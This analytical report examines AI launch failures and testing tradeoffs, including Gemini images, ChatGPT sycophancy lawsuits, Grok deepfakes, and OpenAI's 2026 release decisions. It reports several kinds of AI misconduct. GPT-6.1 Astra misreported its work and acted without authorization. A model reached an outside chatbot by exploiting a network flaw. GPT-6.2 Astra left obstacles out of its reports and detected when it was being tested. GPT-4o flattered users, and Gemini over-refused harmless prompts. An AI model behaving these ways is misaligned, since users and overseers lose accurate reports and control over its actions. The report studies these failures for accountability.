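Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gives Google's explanation. The company had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of earlier image generators, including violent and sexual images. It also wanted the results to suit users worldwide, so a request for football players would produce a range of people. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts.

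A simplified example shows how such a fault can pass a reasonable test:

| How the model behaves | "A football player" | "A medieval English king" |
|---|---|---|
| Never varies ethnicity | Fails | Passes |
| Always varies ethnicity | Passes | Fails |
| Varies it only when the prompt leaves it open | Passes | Passes |

A developer worried about stereotypes would naturally write prompts like the one about football. On those prompts, the second model looks as good as the third. Adding 1,000 more of the same kind would not reveal a difference between them, but ten prompts about kings probably would. Refusals need a separate check, because a model that refuses to draw people produces no incorrect images of them.

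Raghavan does not describe any tests Google ran before the launch. Google may have tested too few historical prompts or none, or it may have seen the problem and launched anyway. The promise of "extensive testing" before the feature's return is only weak evidence that there had been too little before, because companies tend to promise more testing after any failure. Michigan Public (2024) gives the same explanation for the fault but relies on Raghavan for it, so it does not independently confirm what happened inside Google.

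In *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, Platformer reported that a Google spokesperson had promised an improved version "soon". Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate images of people about six months after the pause, at the end of August 2024, starting with paying users. OpenAI undid its GPT-4o update much faster because it could return to an earlier version, while Google had to fix a new feature.

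### What a list of failures leaves out

These four launches are famous because they went badly. The list leaves out hurried launches that went well and careful ones that failed with little publicity, so it cannot show whether haste makes failure more likely.

Suppose companies launch 100 products and withdraw ten, eight of which had been hurried. How strongly this is evidence against hurrying depends on how many of the 100 were hurried.

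| Hurried launches among the 100 | Hurried launches withdrawn | Careful launches withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 of 80, or 10% | 2 of 20, or 10% |
| 20 | 8 of 20, or 40% | 2 of 80, or 2.5% |

Hurrying made no difference in the first row but made withdrawal 16 times as likely in the second. Someone who saw only the ten withdrawn products could not tell the two situations apart.

The missing cases include XiaoIce, a product similar to Tay that had millions of users. OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week in May 2024, and none of the kinds of catastrophe they covered followed. Other releases had problems despite longer testing. Microsoft spent months testing Bing chat, and Anthropic tested its length limits for Claude Code for several weeks.

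Withdrawal is also a poor measure of how bad a product was. ChatGPT appeared two weeks after Meta took down the Galactica demo, and it also invented facts and citations, but OpenAI left it online and it became very popular. Meta had promised that Galactica would help scientists, which probably made its inventions look worse. Each company's willingness to put up with criticism also mattered.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, covers more cases but is still biased toward failures because it leaves out launches where nothing went wrong. Researchers therefore can't use it alone to calculate how often launches fail. It has 28 reports on Tay and 35 on Gemini's images, but those numbers mainly reflect how much the press wrote about each.

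A fairer comparison would include every launch in a given period and record each company's testing before looking at what happened after release. Release notes could supply part of the list, since they include updates that nobody complained about. OpenAI's release notes, for example, list five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, of which the company withdrew one. But release notes omit how many days testers had and what objections they raised, and only the companies have those records.

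## What did the failures cost, and what does testing cost?

Users and bystanders suffered the worst harm that people have linked to these chatbots, but the April 2025 update can have caused little of it because it was live for about four days. The companies lost staff time and some trust, and OpenAI and xAI now face lawsuits and investigations that could cost them far more. Extra testing often costs much less, but it only helps if somebody acts on the results.

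### Harm to ChatGPT's users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases in 2025 of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. They also report that ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

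The real number is probably higher, because reporters hear only about people who come forward or whose families do. OpenAI could not have supplied a better count at the time, since it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. But a crisis during a chatbot conversation may have other causes.

Few of these cases can have begun with the April update. If 50 crises had started at an even rate over six months, about one would have started in any given four days:

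50 × 4 ÷ 180 ≈ 1.1

The true number for those four days could be higher, because HH flattered people more than the previous version did, and a delusion that began that weekend could have lasted for months. But most of the 50 people must have been talking to other versions, such as GG, the March version that OpenAI restored.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), and more people have sued since. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The motion that led to the order describes eight of the cases, five of which are wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product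 Liability Cases*, 2026).

The dates in some of the best-documented cases show how little depends on the April update.

| Person harmed | When | Could the April update have contributed? |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | Died April 11, 2025 | No, he died before the rollout |
| Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg | August 2025 | At most indirectly, since OpenAI had withdrawn it three months earlier |
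| Paul Hebert | Several months of 2025 | For a few days at most |
| Mariah Hill and Garrett Works | Several months | For a few days at most |
| Bowen Wan, 31 | January and February 2026 | No, OpenAI had withdrawn it long before |

Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and lawyers allege that ChatGPT had intensified his mental health crisis, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Hebert's complaint alleges psychological harm and says that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide, according to Tech Observer. Hill and Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis (IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026)).

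Wan's case resembles an April 2025 screenshot in which the model congratulated someone who had stopped taking medication. Wan's parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for their daughter to stop taking her epilepsy drug and praised her for refusing a blood test. She died on February 12, 2026, a day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports. If the allegations are true, undoing the April update did not remove this danger.

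Several of the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and that the model was defective from the start, so their argument doesn't depend on the April 2025 update.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had suicidal thoughts years before he used it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also write that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but that it discouraged him from telling his family and finally explained how to tie a noose. Even if a jury accepted all of these facts, it would still have to decide how much each one mattered.

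The coordinated cases have moved slowly. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). OpenAI tried to stop a separate federal suit over Soelberg's death because a similar one was under way in state court, but the judge refused (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). That ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

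State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026 and eight more states followed on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent, and say it rushed successive releases with too little safety testing. Because these claims concern what OpenAI told the public, they probably depend less on which version a particular person used. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described them as allegations on December 4.

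### What the companies lost

OpenAI's direct losses from the April update look small. Its ChatGPT teams spent several days patching the update, rolling it back and looking for the cause, and users temporarily lost any improvements it had made over the previous version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the episode an embarrassing stumble, but ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users that April to 800 million by October. It might have grown faster without the scandal, but there is no sign in those figures that users left in large numbers.

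Anthropic's faults probably cost its customers more per person, because programmers were paying for work that Claude did badly. The bug that discarded Claude's reasoning also made some of them reach their usage limits early. A company can take on such customers' costs by giving refunds or resetting their limits. Anthropic also paid for the extra computing that the bug caused and for the engineers who spent more than a week looking for it.

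Share prices are little help in measuring any of this. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares in 2025. For a listed company such as Google or Microsoft, a fall after a bad launch is hard to interpret without an event study, which estimates how the share would have moved anyway. If a share falls 4% on a day when the wider market's movement predicts a 3% fall, only the remaining percentage point could be due to the launch. Even that might be normal variation if the share often moves 2% in a day.

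xAI faces the clearest official penalties. Most of the known action against Grok concerns the sexualized images that it made of real people around the start of 2026, and not the prompt and code changes of 2025. Grok produced over 4.4 million images in one week, many of them sexualized, according to Deseret News (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate that at least 23,000 images showed the sexual abuse of children.

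Some governments reacted within days. Indonesia blocked Grok. Malaysia and the Philippines also cut off access, then agreed to restore it in late January after new safety measures were introduced or promised, according to Interaksyon's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes*.

In March, an Amsterdam court prohibited xAI from generating sexual images that undress people without their consent. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that xAI would owe €100,000 for each day it broke the order. The European Audiovisual Observatory adds that the penalty is capped at €10 million.

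Larger investigations have taken longer. The European Commission opened one into X in January, and Vergnolle was still awaiting the outcome on December 3. X's earlier $140 million fine was for something else. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, said in October that it had gathered its evidence but had not yet decided whether X broke the law. Data protection authorities in Ireland and Britain are also investigating, according to PBS's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* and Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Second UK Probe for Grok Sexualized Images* (2026).

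SpaceX, which now owns Grok, told investors that such inquiries could lead to lawsuits and the loss of markets, "which has occurred in the past" (The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026)). According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), the company had reserved over $500 million for possible litigation losses, but the summary does not specify how much of that was for Grok.

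A small part of that sum would have paid for a lot of testing. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Ten more people, at an assumed $500,000 each, would have cost $5 million a year, half the maximum Dutch penalty. They might have prevented the images, but only if xAI had listened to them.

### What testing costs

The tests themselves are usually the cheap part. If ten testers each spent 40 hours on a candidate model at $100 an hour, they would cost $40,000. Generating a million simulated replies at one cent each would add $10,000.

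Delaying a release can cost much more than testing it. If the company earns $10 billion a year and expects the update to raise that by 1%, each day of delay loses it about $270,000 in revenue, and a week loses it $1.9 million, almost 40 times the cost of the tests. These figures are invented, and the estimated loss is too high if customers would subscribe a week later anyway, and too low if they would go to a competitor and stay there. A company can also lose a product altogether, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

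Building a new test costs more than running an old one. To improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, OpenAI consulted 170 mental health professionals and then worked with more than 80 licensed experts on a new evaluation procedure, according to Tom's Hardware. But OpenAI can reuse a finished test on every later model, which lowers the cost per release.

Testing also delays improvements for users, which matters for safety when the new model is safer than the old one. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, gave sycophantic answers less than a third as often as earlier versions, according to OpenAI's own figures. Experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was the safer model. Each extra week of testing before that launch would have left hundreds of millions of people with GPT-4o as their default for another week.

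### The alignment tax and the race to avoid it

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra time and money a developer spends, or the performance it loses, in making a system safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as extra computing and time that slow development. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which calls it a safety tax, also includes the loss of general abilities and argues that developers are more likely to adopt a method when its tax is small.

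By that standard, testing for sycophancy is a small burden. Removing the flattery may be a larger one because users may like the model less, which is what Turley complained about in the Code Orange message.

Competition could push a developer to avoid the tax even if it would prefer to be careful. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. A simple model of a race between two companies follows the same approach.

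Each company chooses a level of care, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its product will not cause a disaster. Care takes time, and one company is ahead by *g*, so its rival can launch first only by choosing a level of care more than *g* below the leader's. If the product is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *m*, where *m* is how much a company minds losing. If it causes a disaster, both get 0.

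Once the leader has chosen *s*, the rival can expect:

- *s* × (1 − *m*) if it lets the leader win
- just under *s* − *g* if it cuts its own care and launches first

Cutting care is worthwhile when *s* − *g* is greater than *s* × (1 − *m*), which simplifies to *s* > *g* ÷ *m*. So the leader can take care only up to *g* ÷ *m* before the rival has a reason to overtake it.

| Lead (*g*) | How much a company minds losing (*m*) | Most care the leader can take |
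|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

Companies do less to make their products safe when they are in a close race or a bitter rivalry, although each would prefer a safe product to a dangerous one.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. Participants who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to what their opponents had done. However, the results may not carry over to companies, which can lose customers and have lawyers to warn them.

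Rivalry is also only one reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes it from impatience for future benefits and disregard for harm to others, either of which could lead a company to hurry even without rivals. The paper also summarizes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies race indefinitely when the risk of a shared disaster is low but not when it is high.

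These models fit a chatbot's personality update rather poorly. No single update wins the market, and a flattering chatbot does not destroy the company's competitors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition can even make products safer, since customers value reliable systems. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prevent forgetfulness in Claude, because programmers who notice it can switch to another tool. But competition for users gave OpenAI no such reason to remove flattery from HH, because the people in its A/B tests preferred that version.

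### When is more testing worth the delay?

A simple rule compares the loss that extra testing can be expected to prevent with the cost of waiting. Extra testing pays when:

(chance of a serious fault) × (chance the test finds it) × (chance the finding changes the decision) × (loss avoided) > (days of delay) × (cost per day)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an update has a serious fault, the test has a 50% chance of finding it, and the release would do 100 units of damage if the fault got through. A unit can be any amount of money or harm. Testing takes five days and costs 0.5 units a day.

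| | Findings change the decision 80% of the time | Findings change the decision 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 1 |
| Cost of delay | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Net result | Gain of 1.5 | Loss of 1.5 |

The test is equally good in both columns. With these numbers, it is worth the delay only if its findings change the decision at least half the time.

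OpenAI's problem in April 2025 was closer to the one in the right-hand column, because the company overruled its testers. Letting their objections block a launch could have made the existing test several times as valuable while adding almost no time.

The rule leaves out false alarms. Suppose the test also wrongly flags 20% of good updates, the company acts on 80% of those warnings, and each good update it holds back means a loss of 5 units. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.72 units, which reduces the benefit in the left-hand column from 4 to 3.28. That is still enough to justify the delay.

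Extra days also become less useful as testing goes on. If a second week raised the chance of finding the fault only from 50% to 60%, it would prevent an expected loss of 0.8 units but cost 2.5 units for the five working days. In that case, the company should stop testing or try a different kind of test.

Nobody outside these companies knows the real values. The chance of a serious fault is especially hard to estimate for a new kind of change, and people can disagree about how to weigh a death against a week's revenue. The rule is more useful for finding which number a decision depends on than for calculating an answer.

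### The case for releasing quickly and reversing quickly

A company that can undo a bad update in days may do better by releasing quickly than by delaying every update to catch the few bad ones. Suppose a fault costs 5 units for each day it is live, and the company always withdraws a faulty update after four days. The loss is then 20 units instead of 100, and the expected benefit of testing falls to:

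0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 units

Over 20 updates, the tests would prevent a loss of 16 units on average, but the delays would cause a loss of 50. Users would have waited for the 18 or so good updates without any benefit from the testing.

This is a reasonable way to handle an awkward tone or a broken menu, because users notice at once and the fix leaves no lasting damage. Much of what people disliked about HH was like this. For example, someone who got an absurd compliment could laugh and post a screenshot. A staged rollout strengthens the argument, because at 5% of users the same fault would do 0.25 units of damage a day, or one unit over four days.

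The argument weakens when the fault is hard to see. OpenAI withdrew HH quickly because its flattery suddenly became absurd, but GG, whose flattery was milder, stayed in use for months. Anthropic took two weeks to fix the hard-to-reproduce bug that discarded Claude's reasoning. If a fault that causes a loss of 5 units a day stays live for 20 days instead of four, the total loss is 100 units again and testing is worth the delay.

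A fast rollback also cannot undo some kinds of harm. xAI could switch off image editing, but it could not recall pictures that people had already downloaded. A user who stops taking medication may die before the company notices a problem. Faults like these can cause large losses on the first day, so a quick rollback prevents much less harm.

A model can become harder to withdraw the longer people use it. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested and the company kept it for paying customers. By the time OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some were trying to build their own copies, and a psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing the model could feel like losing a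 close friend. HH was live too briefly for many people to become attached to it.

### Who pays when a release goes wrong?

The cost rule gives different answers depending on whose losses it counts. Suppose the faulty release would cost 100 units in total, but the company would bear only 30 of them and its users the rest. From the company's point of view, the test that was worth 4 units is now worth:

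0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 units

Since the delay costs 2.5 units, the company would release the update without the test, even though the people affected would be better off overall if it waited. With these numbers, it would test only if it bore more than 62.5 of the 100 units.

The gap is widest when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. The people Grok undressed in pictures could not punish xAI by cancelling a subscription. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok at all in its yearly reports on the risks of its service, and that in one report it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

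Lawsuits and regulation can narrow the gap by making the company bear more of the loss. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives this as the reason drug companies, which also compete to reach the market, rarely compete by cutting safety tests. Regulators can refuse to approve a drug, injured patients can sue, and doctors prefer medicines with a proven record. Customers find it much harder to judge whether an AI model is safe.

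Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% would be €300 million. That fine can change a company's decision only if the company thinks the Commission might impose it, which is why Vergnolle regards the unfinished Grok investigation as a test of Europe's existing rules.

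In the United States, a developer's liability for a faulty update depends heavily on whether courts treat chatbots as products. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts accept that argument, people harmed by a faulty update will find it harder to make its developer pay, though they could still sue on other grounds, such as negligence.

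## Have bad test results stopped releases since 2025?

Bad test results have clearly stopped one major release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become less honest about its own work and more willing to act without permission. But OpenAI has also released several models that it knew were worse than their predecessors in some respects. In its reports on those models, it refers to a safety bar but doesn't give the score that would stop a launch, so it is hard to tell how consistently the company has kept its May 2025 promise to let faults in a model's behavior block a release.

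### Tests for sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI reported sycophancy scores in its system card for GPT-5, which it launched in August 2025. In an offline evaluation on prompts likely to draw out flattery, the latest version of GPT-4o gave sycophantic answers 14.5% of the time and GPT-5's main model 5.2%, a drop of almost two thirds. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

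The A/B figures are more persuasive because they come from real conversations. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If the graders used in training and testing missed similar kinds of flattery, GPT-5 could have kept those kinds while learning to avoid the ones the graders detected.

About a week after launching GPT-5, OpenAI made it warmer because many users found it cold. A similar routine personality change had gone wrong in April, but the company now had a test for sycophancy. It wrote on X that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality. It gave no figures, so readers could not tell whether the test was large enough to detect a small rise.

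OpenAI also began to publish safety reports on updates to existing products. For the April 2025 update, it had published only a short release note. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers an update to ChatGPT's default model that was meant to improve its answers to people in distress. The report appeared 24 days after the update went live on October 3, 2025. The following summer, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers another change of default model, appeared on the day of the change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October 2026 release, lists separate tests for users under 18, mental health conversations and deceptive interactions with users.

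### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported on September 28 that the company had decided against it. The Wall Street Journal interviewed OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, and reported that the model had "regressed in two areas", deception and failing to seek authorization (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*).

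The model did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. For example, a model like this, if asked to tidy a shared calendar, might delete a colleague's meetings without asking and then report that it had only removed duplicates.

GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, stopping less often before a task was finished. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain said the company had to find the right line between keeping a model within its scope and getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult. These aims conflict because some obstacles are faults to work around and others are deliberate limits, and a model trained to get past every obstacle will also bypass the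 limits.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's process had changed. In April 2025, the company had let favorable results outweigh a warning about behavior. This time it gave up the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems with deception and reliability, both of which it had promised to treat as reasons to block a launch. It did so even though customers would have welcomed a model that finished more of its work.

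The circumstances also made cancellation easier to justify. OpenAI's models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had accessed Australian government websites without authorization. Florida was asking a court to restrict the company's development of new models. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development. If OpenAI had then sold a model that ignored its users' limits, the next incident would have been much harder to explain. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so customers already had a new model. The same test results might not have stopped the launch if OpenAI had been under less scrutiny or if more revenue had depended on the release.

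OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company planned to look for the cause of the regression and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behavior. ITPro notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

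A rule that only blocks launches cannot prevent harm from a model that the company runs itself, and most of OpenAI's known incidents in 2026 happened during its own training and testing. Jain said that development should be safe inside the company too, but that the bar was extremely high for models it ships to users.

In September, OpenAI suspended training of its most powerful models after one of them exploited a flaw in its network settings and reached an outside chatbot during a test. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) points out that this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the suspension was a separate decision from the one about Astra.

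OpenAI still released other models in the GPT-6.1 family: GPT-6.1 Sol and, in late October, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, lists tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. OpenAI evidently judged each model separately, which makes sense if the regression came from Astra's own training.

### Dangerous abilities and bad behavior

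Test results had already delayed GPT-6 Astra, the version before the cancelled one, but for a different reason. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its rules on catastrophic risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model the following month.

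If a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can often add safeguards, such as software that blocks requests for help with an attack. It can also restrict access to the model. According to ITPro, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organizations. Both measures work less well for a model that misleads its own users, because the fault appears during ordinary, legitimate work.

OpenAI's published risk levels determine which precautions it takes rather than whether it can release a model. GPT-6.2 Astra met the critical level for hacking, and OpenAI released it in November with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. There is no similar published scale for flattery or dishonesty.

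### Releases that went ahead

OpenAI has disclosed regressions in several models that it released anyway. GPT-5.2 Instant, from December 2025, did worse than its predecessor on one safety test. OpenAI found that some of the apparent errors were grading mistakes, but that the model had regressed in some cases involving illicit activity. It said it would investigate this for future updates.

GPT-5.6 followed in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in programming tasks the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, including taking actions nobody had asked for, though the rates remained low. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra two months later partly because of a similar fault. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, a review of the same document, Zvi concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, was too willing to override users' restrictions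 and had "a lying problem".

The three GPT-5.6 models also did worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding gory content. On a set of difficult prompts, GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers 80% of the time, while the GPT-5.6 models scored 71%, 60% and 59%. These figures overstate how often the models fail in normal use because OpenAI built the set from cases its models had handled badly.

OpenAI used Deployment Simulation to estimate how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in real conversations. OpenAI forecast that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that prohibited answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It noted the relative increase in sexual content but said that the rate was low and the model met its "safety bar in this area". The card gives no figure for that bar alongside the forecast.

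### A less flattering model that makes more mistakes

The update most similar to the April 2025 case was a change to GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI had released to ChatGPT's free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan on October 7, 2026. On October 29, OpenAI replaced that version with one meant to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's addendum to the model's system card, the new version made more factual errors on all six of the company's measures and scored lower on health questions.

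| | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, OpenAI's main set of health questions | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average length of HealthBench answers, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

The main HealthBench score is adjusted for length, so its fall probably does not just reflect that shorter answers contain less. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the drop of 3.05 points on MentalHealthBench. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97 points, which measures how much it would typically vary if OpenAI repeated the test with other samples. If the old score was equally uncertain and the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

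√(0.97² + 0.97²) ≈ 1.37 points

The drop is about 2.2 times that size. Two equally good versions would differ by at least this much only about 3% of the time.

OpenAI did not give comparable evidence of how much the update reduced flattery. Infobae cites the AI news site Mixed, which pointed out that OpenAI's announcement included no sample conversations and no comparison of how much each version flattered people. Readers therefore can't judge whether the improvement justified the two-point drop on HealthBench. Many people would accept that drop if the update had halved sycophancy, but fewer would accept it for a barely noticeable change in tone.

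### Omitted obstacles in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, less than two months after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But its reports on its work were more likely to leave out obstacles it had identified, such as a missing file.

An accountant might ask the model to check a year's payments against the bank statements. If the statement for March is missing, the model could check the other eleven months and report that everything matched. Each comparison it made would be correct, but the accountant would wrongly believe that the model had checked March.

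This is uncomfortably close to what Jain had said about GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short partly in how it reported its work to users. There might be reasons to treat the two models differently, since GPT-6.2 Astra had not become worse at staying within its permissions, and leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than lying about an action. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex made the omissions much less common, though these presumably don't help people who use the model through other software.

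The new model had also become easier to jailbreak with prompts designed to get around its refusals. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, Zvi praised the company for reporting the problem plainly and said the change had partly fixed it.

All these results are harder to interpret because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when OpenAI was testing it. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Zvi argues that tests are becoming more misleading, so an unchanged score may hide a decline. Deployment Simulation partly addresses this problem because its prompts come from real conversations.

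### When is a known regression acceptable?

A rule against releasing any model that scores worse on a test would stop nearly all releases, including good ones, because a company that runs many tests will usually see at least one score fall by chance. Some declines will be real but small, and a model can still be better overall. People who use it for programming may gain far more from a new version than they lose from slightly worse answers about history.

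The developer also has to compare the new model with what users would otherwise have. The October 29 version of GPT-6 Luna made more factual errors than the October 7 version it replaced, but fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, released in August, so free users were still getting more accurate answers than they had in the summer. Keeping the October 7 version would have given them fewer errors but longer and more flattering answers.

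Disclosing such a tradeoff makes it easier to defend because customers can respond. A hospital that reads about lower HealthBench scores can test the new version before using it. But most people who use free ChatGPT will never read an addendum to a system card, and they cannot choose to keep the old version. OpenAI therefore has more responsibility to choose well for them than when it offers several models to a company with its own testers.

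A regression is hardest to defend when it could cause irreversible harm. A 2% rise in bad medication advice is worse than a 2% rise in clumsy sentences, even though the two would look the same on a chart. The developer should also be able to show that the benefit is real, which OpenAI did not do for the reduced flattery in GPT-6 Luna.

### What would a published threshold add?

OpenAI blocked GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders can't tell from its published statements what rule it used to decide. It has published no test scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, the cancelled model. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra, but it may have been better than GPT-5.6, which OpenAI considered good enough in July.

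The comparison is harder still because OpenAI and an outside tester got different results for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These findings could both be correct, since a model may stay within limits in office work but exceed them when it is trying to break into a computer. A developer that requires a new model to be no worse than the last one therefore has to specify which test it will use to compare them.

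A threshold set in advance would make it harder to lower the standard as a launch date approaches, and would prevent small declines from adding up across releases. In this invented example, the rate at which a model hides obstacles from its user rises by 0.9 percentage points with each release. One rule allows a rise of up to one point per release, and the other limits the rate to 5%.

| Release | Rate of hidden obstacles | No more than one point worse | Below 5% |
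|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | Starting point | Passes |
| B | 4.9% | Passes | Passes |
| C | 5.8% | Passes | Fails |
| D | 6.7% | Passes | Fails |

A company that only compared each model with its predecessor would approve all four, although the fault had become two thirds more common.

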